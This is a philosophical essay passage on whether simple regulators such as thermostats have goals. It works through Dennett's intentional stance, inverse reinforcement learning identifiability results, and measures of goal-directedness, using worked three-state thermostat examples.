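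Bennett thinks that Dennett should exclude thermostats from the systems whose behaviour we explain by beliefs and desires. According to Bennett's "unity condition", we may explain behaviour this way only if the beliefs and desires unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe everything it does as one movement in response to one stimulus, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Now suppose another animal runs, swims or climbs in response to various sights and smells, and these episodes share only that each was a chance to get food. We then need the idea of getting food to say what the animal is doing. Whether behaviour meets this condition depends on the behaviour itself, not on who is watching.

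The unity condition can also help us decide what a system's goal is. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it might want its companions to climb a tree, or it might want them to think there is a leopard nearby. If it also calls when the sensible response to a leopard would be something other than climbing, the second interpretation is better. A thermostat has only one kind of response to one kind of input, so we have no similar evidence for choosing between interpretations of its goal.

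Someone who wants to keep thermostats on Dennett's scale can cite Bennett's concessions that a thermostat has the bare skeleton of a goal, which a vending machine lacks, and that the unity condition is a matter of degree. But Bennett adds that some things fall off the bottom of a scale. Whether thermostats do seems to depend partly on where we decide the scale should end.

### Whether a goal needs a cause inside the system

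Chris Leong, commenting on jbkjr's essay, argued that being predictable as an agent is only part of what people mean by agency. They also expect something inside the object to have goals, consider what would happen if it acted differently, and choose accordingly. If somebody moves a steel ball with a hidden magnet, as in Leong's example, the ball might be easy to predict as an agent, but nothing inside it does these things.

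Dennett's defenders can answer that we were predicting the ball together with whoever is moving it, since the predictions fail if we take the magnet away. The best interpretation is therefore of that larger system. This seems right, but it makes the intentional stance depend on knowing what would happen without the magnet. An observer who never looked under the table would attribute the goal to the ball alone.

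Dennett argues that only a system with a complicated interior could behave in ways that call for a rich interpretation, so his test puts indirect demands on the mechanism. He considers it beyond doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in people's behaviour, and he holds that this could be true even if no matching pattern in their brains produces it.

Bennett adds that a goal which fits everything an animal has done so far might fit by accident. Suppose an animal has got food by running and climbing, and now has to dig for it. If running and climbing depend on separate mechanisms, it's not obvious why they should be evidence about digging. Bennett thinks there are two good reasons to expect it to dig. Evolution may have kept all these mechanisms because they bring food, or the animal may have learnt from experience what brings food. Either would make it more than a coincidence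 that its movements all serve one end. A thermostat's movements all come from a single mechanism, so there is no coincidence to explain, and no reason to expect it to find a new way of warming the room.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also commenting on jbkjr's essay, accepted the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency but thought it left out something important. Arguments that an AI system may be dangerous often say that it will pursue a bad goal in circumstances nobody has yet observed. If having the goal just means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour, we still need a reason to expect the goal to predict its behaviour in those circumstances. Shah thought this reason would have to come from elsewhere, for example from how the system works inside.

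jbkjr replied that we can require a good interpretation to succeed in new conditions as well as old ones. To find one that does, we will need assumptions about the system's mechanism, but these supplement the intentional stance and do not replace it as an account of what agency is. Shah agreed with this. The objection therefore leaves Dennett's account of goals standing, but limits what we can learn from a goal that has merely worked so far.

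Suppose an observer has predicted a thermostat's behavior perfectly all winter by assuming that it wants the room at 20 °C and always knows the room's temperature. The first time a candle warms the thermostat's sensor strip, this observer will expect the heater to come on as the room cools, and it won't. A second observer, who assumed that the thermostat wants a warm strip, will predict this correctly, although nothing that happened over the winter favored that assumption. A third, who had opened the thermostat and found a single sensor, could have predicted the result under either interpretation, by giving the thermostat a false belief about the room or a true one about the strip. Once we know about the sensor, the two interpretations make the same predictions again, and predictive success gives no further reason to choose between them.

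## How many goals fit one pattern of behaviour

A thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of a warm room, the goal of a warm strip, and probably many other goals. We could not count them all in a real house, but counting is easier with a model thermostat that has only three readings and two actions, because we can check every policy it might have followed.

In machine learning, the general problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to work out the reward function from the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observed an optimal controller could work out what it was minimising.

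### A thermostat with three readings

Suppose a room can be Cold, OK or Hot. At each step the thermostat sets a heater to on or off. The room moves up one state if the heater is on and down one if it is off, except that a Hot room stays Hot with the heater on and a Cold room stays Cold with it off. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on when the room is Cold and off when it is OK or Hot. A room that starts Cold therefore alternates between Cold and OK, a crude version of the heating cycle in a real house.

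Here are four reward functions that the thermostat might be maximising:

- The comfort reward gives 1 for each step in OK.
- The economy reward also gives 1 for each step in OK, but takes away 0.1 for each step in which the thermostat chooses "on".
- The rule reward gives 1 for each act that follows the thermostat's policy.
- The zero reward gives 0 whatever happens.

To compare policies, we add up all future rewards but count later ones less. We multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is 0.9 in this example. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total from any starting state.

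The thermostat's policy is optimal for the comfort reward. Neither act keeps the room in OK, so the room can be in OK at most every other step. Starting from OK, the policy earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ and so on, or about 5.26. It is not the only optimal policy, because a thermostat that turned the heater *on* in OK would make the room alternate between OK and Hot and would earn the same.

It is the only optimal one for the economy reward. Both cycles need the heater every other step, but the cycle through Cold uses it one step later, and discounting makes a later cost smaller. Starting from OK, the discounted return is about 4.79 for the cycle through Cold and about 4.74 for the cycle through Hot. Heating a Cold room is also worthwhile, because it costs 0.1 and leads to a reward at the next step with a discounted value of 0.9. The same holds for any heating cost above zero and below γ.

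The thermostat's policy is also the only optimal policy for the rule reward. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10, and any departure from it lowers the total. With the zero reward, all eight possible policies (two acts in each of three states) earn nothing, so they are all optimal, including the thermostat's.

We can't pick out a system's real goal just by asking for a reward function that only its policy maximises. That requirement would exclude the zero reward, but it would also exclude the comfort reward, which is the most natural of the four, and keep the rule reward, which amounts to a goal of doing whatever the thermostat does.

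### All the temperatures it might prefer

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for the reward function *R* if and only if, for every act *a*,

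(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, *P*_π and *P*_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the act *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward from each state when the system follows the policy. So the condition means that the policy always leads to a state at least as valuable as any other act would.

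For our thermostat this comes down to two comparisons. Let *r* be the reward for being in a state and *V* the discounted total from it. In Cold, the thermostat moves the room to OK when it could have left it Cold, so *V*(OK) must be at least *V*(Cold). The difference between these works out as (*r*(OK) − *r*(Cold))/(1 + γ). In OK, it moves the room to Cold when it could have moved it to Hot. Both of those states lead straight back to OK, so *V*(Cold) − *V*(Hot) is just *r*(Cold) − *r*(Hot). What it does in Hot adds no further condition. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when

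*r*(OK) ≥ *r*(Cold) ≥ *r*(Hot)

Infinitely many reward functions satisfy this, but many of them differ only trivially. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. They compare choosing between such functions to choosing between dollars and cents. We can remove these differences by setting the highest reward to 1 and the lowest to 0. Unless all three rewards are equal, this leaves OK at 1, Hot at 0, and Cold at some number *x* from 0 to 1.

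The remaining rewards differ substantially in how they value a Cold room. If *x* is 0, the reward is the comfort reward, and a Cold room is as bad as a Hot one. If *x* is 1, a Cold room is as good as an OK one, and the thermostat's only aim is to avoid Hot. Every value in between also fits the thermostat's behaviour, and for those values its policy is the only optimal one. So even if we know that the thermostat's goal concerns the room's temperature, we can't determine from its behaviour how bad a Cold room is under that goal.

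### Reversing the wiring

Now suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, so that "on" cools the room by one state and "off" lets it warm by one state. Someone who wanted the room to be OK, and knew about the change, would choose "off" in Cold and "on" in Hot. The table gives the best acts in Cold, OK and Hot, in that order. The economy reward still subtracts 0.1 for each "on".

| Reward function | Original wiring | Reversed wiring |
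|---|---|---|
| Comfort | on, either, off | off, either, on |
| Economy | on, off, off | off, off, on |
| Rule | on, off, off | on, off, off |
| Zero | either, either, either | either, either, either |

The thermostat behaves as before. If the room is Cold, it outputs "on" and the room stays Cold forever. If the room is OK, it outputs "off", and the room becomes Hot and stays that way.

Someone who saw only the rewired thermostat might think that it disliked comfortable rooms. Its behaviour would be optimal, for example, if it got a reward of 1 for Hot, 0.95 for Cold and 0 for OK. In general, Ng and Russell's condition now requires *r*(Hot) to be at least as high as *r*(OK) and *r*(Cold). The original wiring required *r*(OK) ≥ *r*(Cold) ≥ *r*(Hot). Both requirements are met only if all three rewards are equal. So if the thermostat has the same reward function throughout, and acts optimally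 under both wirings, it cannot prefer any room temperature to another.

The rule reward still fits the thermostat's behaviour because it scores the thermostat's acts, and the electrician changed only their effects. The zero reward still fits because it gives every act the same score. Both goals are empty in the sense that no change to the room could stop the thermostat from meeting them.

However, the test works only if a system with a goal would take account of the new wiring. If an electrician swapped the light switches in somebody's hall, that person would press the wrong one for a day or two. We would say that they had a false belief about the switches, not that they had stopped wanting light. One can likewise say that the thermostat still wants the room to be OK and wrongly believes that "on" will warm it. The experiment excludes only the combination of that goal with a true belief about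 the wiring. But unlike the person, who soon learns which switch works, the thermostat would have to keep its false belief for ever.

### What we can learn from several environments

We can learn far more by testing an agent in different environments if it does adjust to them. Cao and colleagues explain that we might want to run such tests because we may need the agent's specific reward function to predict what it will do in other environments. Any reward function that fits its behaviour will reproduce what it does in its present one.

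Suppose we want to find *x*, the value that an agent places on a Cold room. We put the agent in a Cold room and let it choose "on" or "off". If it chooses "on", the room becomes OK with probability *p* and Hot otherwise, and then stays that way whatever the agent does. If it chooses "off", the room stays Cold and the agent can choose again. An optimal agent will choose "on" if *p* is greater than *x* and "off" if *p* is less. We can start with *p* at one half and halve the remaining range each time, so that ten environments fix *x* to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove, much more generally, that if an experimenter can set up any environment with the same states and acts, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the agent's reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant.

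Watching an agent in a single environment does not identify its reward function, even if the agent cooperates. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about an earlier proposal, in which a person and a machine act together in one environment so that the person can help the machine discover what the person wants.

If we ran the gambling experiment on our thermostat, it would switch to "on" in Cold and so accept every gamble, however bad, and we would conclude that *x* was 0. But if we swapped the two acts, so that "off" was the gamble and "on" kept the room Cold, the thermostat would refuse every gamble, however good, and we would conclude that *x* was 1. The result depends on which act we make the gamble, so the thermostat has no value of *x* for the experiment to measure.

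Amin and Singh also observe that no series of experiments can exclude the zero reward, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real preference would do. They therefore count a method as successful if it recovers every reward function that is not constant, and allow it to give any answer when the reward is constant. That seems reasonable for a person driving a car or a mouse in a maze, since nobody seriously doubts that they want something, but whether a thermostat wants anything is the question at issue.

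### A goal for a slightly unreliable thermostat

Cao and colleagues study agents whose choices are partly random. Such an agent usually takes the act with the higher value but sometimes takes the other, and the number λ measures how much it gains from varying its choices. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the agent chooses act *a* in state *s*. For any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, they show that exactly one reward function would produce the observed policy with *v* as the agent's expected totals:

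*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ*E*[*v*(*s*′)]

The last term is the discounted average of *v* over the states *s*′ that the act may lead to. We can choose *v* freely, so each state has one free number. In the three-state model, a reward function has six numbers, one for each act in each state. The policy fixes three of them and leaves three free.

They then prove that we can recover the reward function, up to a constant, if we observe an agent with the same rewards under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. The original and reversed wirings are different enough, because if we write the formula for each wiring and require the two formulas to agree for all six pairs of state and act, only a constant remains free.

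The theorem doesn't apply to our thermostat as it stands, because the thermostat never chooses at random. But suppose its contact is slightly unreliable, so that it follows its rule 99% of the time in every state, whether or not the wiring is reversed. With λ equal to 1, the formula then gives a single reward function, which assigns log 0.99 to following the rule and log 0.01 to breaking it, a difference of about 4.6. This is the rule reward on a different scale, so the unique goal we get from knowing both environments completely is one of the empty ones.

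Someone who thinks the thermostat aims at a warm room will reply that the method assumed the thermostat knew about the rewiring. This objection is fair, and it makes the unique answer less impressive than it looks. The method can find the only reward function that an agent of the assumed kind could have, but it cannot show whether the thermostat is an agent of that kind.

The uniqueness also depends on scoring only states and acts. Ng and others proved in 1999 that if rewards may also depend on the state an act leads to, we can alter them without changing the optimal policies in any environment. We give each state a "potential", and at each step add γ times the potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the present one. Suppose we alter the comfort reward by giving Cold a potential of 10 and the other states 0. Moving from OK to Cold now earns 1 + 9 = 10, and moving back earns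 −10. Although the new reward seems to favour making the room cold, the −10 comes one step later and is discounted to −9, so a full cycle still earns 1. Over a whole history, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the room's starting state.

No rewiring would distinguish the altered comfort reward from the original. But the two should not count as different goals, because they rank all histories that begin in the same state in the same order. They differ in when the reward is given, as two accountants might record the same profit in different years.

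### Systems that may be bad at getting what they want

So far we have assumed that the thermostat acts optimally, apart from some randomness. People often don't act optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational they are. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy, while a human one might be forgetful or short-sighted. We observe only the policy, and have to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

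Without further assumptions, any reward function at all fits any policy, since there is always some planner that would turn the one into the other. For our thermostat, the possible pairs include:

- a planner that maximises the discounted total, with the comfort reward;
- a planner that produces the thermostat's policy whatever the reward, with the zero reward;
- a planner that takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with the rule reward;
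- a planner that minimises the discounted total, with a reward of −1 for each step in OK.

The last of these describes a thermostat that has the goal of keeping the room uncomfortable and is as bad as possible at achieving it. Observing the thermostat in more environments won't necessarily narrow down its goal, because a suitable planner can account for whatever it does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. We can get the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code then produce the pair with the zero reward or the pair with the rule reward, so these empty pairs are never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the signs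 of both parts also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot separate a sensible pair from its opposite.

They also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than the empty ones, because it would have to specify all our biases in detail. This point does not apply to thermostats, which have no biases. "It maximises the time in OK" is about as short as the rule, so simplicity gives us little reason to prefer either.

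The reversed pair may be less of a problem for thermostats than for people. If we opened a machine and found that it stored −1 for OK and chose the act with the lowest total, we would treat lower numbers as better. Saying that the machine wants discomfort and always fails to get it would add nothing. We can say that a person wants something and systematically fails to get it because we have other evidence of what they want, such as their disappointment.

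Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about one another's preferences, they must already share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These shared assumptions may also explain why nearly everyone says that a thermostat wants a warm room. Taylor suspected in 1950 that we tacitly rely on human purposes to identify a machine's goal, and the theorem shows that we have to rely on something besides the machine's behaviour.

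### Choosing the beliefs to fit the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given. McGregor and colleagues instead let the observer choose both the system's goal and the environment the system "believes" it is in. They call this combination a teleo-environment. It receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and at each step may produce a success, which the system cannot see. The system counts as optimal if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once.

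This does not depend on the actual environment. The rewired thermostat is optimal for a teleo-environment in which "on" still warms the room, so we can still say it wants the room to be OK. Reversing the wiring ruled out that goal only because we required the thermostat's beliefs to be true.

Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a "doom" environment in which success never comes. All policies do equally badly there, so all are optimal, just as they are when the reward is always zero. They also prove that the policies that can be *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment are exactly the deterministic ones, which never choose at random.

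One half of the proof shows that a policy that sometimes chooses at random cannot be the only optimal policy. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well as the mixture.

For the other half, they construct an environment to test any deterministic policy. For our thermostat, the environment sends readings of Cold, OK and Hot at random. As long as every act so far has followed the thermostat's rule, each step brings success with probability three quarters. The first act that breaks the rule removes any later chance of success. A thermostat that always follows the rule is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of having failed at every step so far shrinks towards zero. One that breaks the rule with its first act has only one chance of success, and fails with probability one quarter.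 Breaking the rule later carries a smaller risk of failure, but the risk is never zero.

This test does not pick out the policies we would call goal-directed. A stone passes because it does the same thing whatever happens, while a thermostat whose contact occasionally sticks at random fails, although it regulates the room far better. McGregor and colleagues regard the result as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues try to do this by comparing agent and device descriptions. They can answer that they compared only a short list of goals, but they would then have to justify the list.

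Requiring a system's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new readings doesn't exclude the artificial descriptions either. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after each reading the policy remains optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the odd addition that the system must always assume it has not yet succeeded. It must assume this because only one success counts, so its acts matter only if it has not had one.

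The result changes if we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember passing any. The probability of success is the chance of continuing multiplied by the chance of leaving, which is highest when both are one half. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time. A driver with a memory would always succeed. So whether a goal accounts for a system's policy can depend on which other policies were available to it.

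### Maximising utility without having a goal

Shah made a similar point in 2018 in reply to an argument about advanced AI. Decision theorists have shown that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some people inferred that a highly capable AI system would pursue goals, because it would avoid inconsistent choices. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed.

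Any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct one by assigning 1 to each act that the system would take after a given history, and 0 to every other act. This extends the rule reward to systems with a memory. Even a robot that only twitched would maximise such a function.

The comment accepts that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also disputes Shah's conclusion from the argument. Someone can believe that consistency pushes systems towards having goals and still agree that a utility function alone doesn't show that a system has a goal.

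The premise that any behaviour maximises some utility function is true only if the function can score acts or whole histories, not just states. Take a thermostat with the original wiring that turns the heater on in Cold, off in OK and on in Hot. In Cold it chooses OK over Cold, in OK it chooses Cold over Hot, and in Hot it chooses Hot over OK. These choices form a cycle, so no reward function on states can explain them unless it gives all three states the same reward. The opposite policy, off in Cold, on in OK and off in Hot, has the same problem. The other six policies each fit some reward function that prefers one state to another.

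This lets us exclude the rule reward by requiring that goals concern the state of the world and not the system's own acts, but that requirement excludes too much. Someone may want to dance, or to keep a promise, without caring much about the state of the world afterwards. More plausibly, a goal can concern acts, but we need some reason to attribute such a goal beyond the fact that the system performs them. With a dancer, that reason might be the effort they put into learning the steps.

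### The difference that a mechanism makes

These theorems don't determine which of the fitting goals is best to attribute. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this about their own framework. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail, and they suspect that a way of ranking descriptions will come from studying agents with limited abilities. Abel and colleagues think that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because even if we are free to choose our assumptions, some of them can be tested and fail. For example, the assumption that a system prefers some temperatures to others and adjusts when the wiring changes led to false predictions about the thermostat.

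The theorems also do not cover how a system represents its goal. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar but has never thought that the square of the number is 49. Their framework cannot distinguish between the two beliefs, because both pick out the same state of the jar.

More importantly, the theorems mostly leave out what is inside the system. McGregor and colleagues prove that many goals would remain possible even if we knew how the system would respond to every possible series of readings. Its mechanism might still determine which of those goals it has.

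Two boxes could follow our thermostat's policy but work differently inside. One contains three switches, set to on, off and off. The other stores a table of what each act does to the room, a score of 1 for OK and a penalty of 0.1 for "on", and calculates the best act each time. As long as nobody changes the table, the boxes will respond identically to every reading. But someone who opened the second box would have good evidence that it was maximising the economy reward, and could test this by correcting its table after the electrician's visit. It would then choose "off" in Cold and "on" in Hot. Some accounts define agents by their capacity to adapt in this way.

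The first box has no table to correct. We could reset its switches by hand, but then we would be the ones working out which settings keep the room OK. An ordinary thermostat is like the first box. The test for the controlled variable can rule out some of its possible goals, but the device stores no score that would make one of the remaining goals the right one.

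## Whether an account of agency needs a fixed goal

Most ways of identifying a thermostat's goal leave more than one candidate, and the few that leave only one, such as consulting a written specification, rely on something outside the device. This makes it plausible that nothing settles which goal a simple regulator has, which is one step of the argument from the unsettled goal. If this step is true, it could support any of three conclusions about goal-based accounts of agency, but each conclusion needs a further premise.

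### What follows if nothing settles the goal

To conclude that simple regulators are not agents because nothing determines which goal they have, one must assume that a system has a goal only if something determines which goal it is. This premise applies to animals too, and nothing obvious determines whether a frog aims at food or at small, dark, moving things. Anyone who excludes the thermostat on this ground must also exclude the frog, or find something that determines the frog's goal but not the thermostat's.

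One could also conclude that the goal criterion cannot classify regulators, so that it is neither true nor false that a thermostat is an agent. This conclusion requires the premise that if nothing settles which goal a system has, nothing settles whether it has one. That premise is doubtful in general, but it is more plausible when reasonable ways of identifying goals disagree about whether the system has a goal at all. They disagree in this case, since Powers would say that the thermostat has a goal and Taylor would say that it has none.

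The most drastic conclusion is that the criterion fails for every system, including people. This would require showing that people's goals are as indefinite as a thermostat's and that people are agents anyway. Quine's thesis about translation might establish the first claim, but many philosophers reject the thesis. The theorems about reward functions do not establish that claim, because they concern what we can infer from behaviour, and a person's brain may determine their goals even when their behaviour fits several.

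### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues defend something close to the second conclusion and extend it to nearly every system. They argue that a system is or is not an agent only relative to a reference frame. A reference frame consists of four prior choices, one for each condition they adapt from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

To judge whether a system is an agent, we first have to choose its boundary. If a learning program processes its observations through a neural network, we could count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. We also have to choose which variables to use in tracing the causes of an action. Abel and colleagues argue that this choice affects even the judgment that a bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not knock itself over. To judge whether the system has a goal, we need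 a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Finally, we need a standard for adaptation. A thermostat adapts if it only has to change its output when the room gets cold, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same readings.

Abel and colleagues use a broken thermostat, which fits the goal of always outputting 20°, to show why they think a principle for goals is necessary. But this device also fails the adaptation condition, even by the lenient standard that a working thermostat meets, because its output never changes. Observers with different frames can therefore disagree about the working thermostat and still agree about the broken one. This is compatible with Abel and colleagues' claim about adaptation, which they make for many systems, not all.

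In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues object that frames would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of a system. The objection is too quick, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 metres per second relative to the track, and neither is the passenger's only correct speed.

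However, physics also has rules for converting measurements from one frame to another. Someone who knows the train's speed can work out the passenger's speed along the track from their speed in the carriage. Abel and colleagues give no such rules, and they acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames rigorously or proved their main claim formally. Such rules seem possible for boundaries. If we move the heater from the thermostat's surroundings into the system, we can calculate the larger system's output from the smaller one's, because the heater produces 2,000 watts of heat when the contact is closed.

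Choosing a principle for meaningful goals is more like choosing a definition than changing a frame of reference. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers redefined "planet". Whether any word applies depends on its definition, so if frame-dependence meant only this, it would be no special threat to agency. It would be a threat if no principle were better than any other. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they leave open which ways of choosing a frame are defensible and mention predictive power as a possible guide.

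### Having a goal without having exactly one

A defender of goal-based accounts can instead argue that a system can have a goal even if nothing settles which one. A cloud's boundary is similar. We could draw it through one layer of droplets or through another slightly further out, and no fact about the cloud makes either choice correct. But every reasonable way of describing the cloud gives it a boundary, so it has one, even though no particular surface is definitely the boundary. Perhaps a thermostat likewise has some goal but no particular one, as McCarthy's rule for competing ascriptions suggested.

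The comparison is helpful but not exact. The candidates for a cloud's edge nearly coincide, while the candidates for a thermostat's goal can differ widely. A candle can make the thermostat's strip five degrees warmer than the room, and following a rule is not a temperature at all. A more serious difficulty is that the reply works only if every reasonable description of the thermostat includes some goal. The instruction "if it is cold, heat" predicts the device's behavior as well as any goal does, and if we accept it as a complete description, then at least one reasonable description includes no goal. We therefore need an independent reason to think that the thermostat has a goal, such as the presence of negative feedback. We already have an independent reason to think that a cloud has an edge, because the air is full of droplets in one place and clear in another.

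A goal might also be incomplete. In the three-state model, the thermostat's behaviour fits any reward function that ranks the temperatures in a certain order, however heavily it penalises a cold room. We could take the ranking alone to be the goal. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) allows for incomplete goals, since its working definition of an agent includes a goal specification that is "possibly partial, possibly evolving". The definition still excludes some systems, such as a robot that follows a predefined path, because the robot does not work out how to pursue a goal as it goes along.

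An incomplete goal is one goal with gaps in it. This idea fits well for a thermostat whose goal leaves open how bad the cold is, or whether the target is a band or an exact temperature. It fits less well for the choice between a warm room and a warm strip, because these are two different goals rather than two ways of completing the same one.

### Measuring goal-directedness towards a stated goal

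We can name a goal and ask how strongly a system is directed at it, instead of asking which goal the system has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this, based on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the named goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

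Since a system can pursue a goal badly, they consider every average score that it could achieve on the goal. For each score, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system. For a system with policy π that makes one choice among *n* acts, and a utility function *U* that represents the goal, the measure is

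MEG_*U*(π) = max_π′ *E*_π[log π′(act | input)] − log(1/*n*)

Here π′ ranges over the policies just described, and *E*_π is the average over what the system actually does. The abbreviation stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", where entropy is a measure of randomness.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, equally often, and moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

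We can do the same calculation for a very simple thermostat. Suppose the room starts out cold or warm equally often, and the thermostat makes it comfortable by heating it when it is cold and not heating it when it is warm.

| Device | Directed at a comfortable room | Directed at a running heater |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 |
| Contact stuck closed | 0 | 0.69 |
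| Contact that opens and closes at random | 0 | 0 |

Once we name comfort as the goal, the measure distinguishes the working thermostat from the one with the stuck contact, but not from the one wired backwards, because a device that always prevents comfort is as predictable as one that always produces it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest a negative score for systems that do worse than chance.

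The measure can also cover a class of goals by taking the highest score for any goal in the class. A system can then be strongly goal-directed even if several goals tie for the highest score, which fits the view that a thermostat has some goal without having exactly one. But MacDermott and colleagues note that if the class includes enough goals about the system's own actions, every system that never chooses at random gets the maximum score. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as the state of the surroundings. Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021), in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, similarly conclude that a definition of goal-directedness cannot count every utility function as a goal.

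MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, each time giving the agent the best policy for the enlarged goal. The agent's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier goal. Its best score for any goal in a broad class stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the enlarged goal did.

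This improves on plasticity and persistence, which favoured "10 °C or above" over a band around 20 °C. Many policies keep a room above 10 °C in mild weather, so the thermostat's success at doing so is weak evidence that it is directed at that goal. But the experiment also shows that the highest-scoring goal can be narrower than the one a designer intended.

The measure is also biased against outcomes further along the causal chain. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. If a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, its score for comfort can never exceed its score for temperature. We therefore can't use the measure to justify choosing comfort over temperature as the thermostat's goal.

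Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem of granularity, or how broadly to describe a goal, remains. If a mouse has only ever met one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any cheese" predict its movements equally well, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both goals the same score. The measure can distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one when different policies do well on them, but not when the two goals have never called for different behaviour. We would have to offer the mouse another piece of cheese to tell which goal better predicts its movements.

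Their other examples are less damaging. In one, the maze has no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the maze without cheese zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They are right, but this seems harmless if we read the score as a measure of evidence. A thermostat whose wires to the heater have been cut also scores zero for a warm room, as a brick does. Its effects on the room provide no evidence of a goal, but it could still have one.

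Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can identify a system's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learnt. The program did no better than chance. They infer that systems can realise the same goal in too many different ways for us to identify it from their internal workings. The experiment is weak support for so general a claim, since a better program might have succeeded, as they partly concede. It also has little bearing on thermostats, whose internal workings are easy to understand but are still compatible with several goals.

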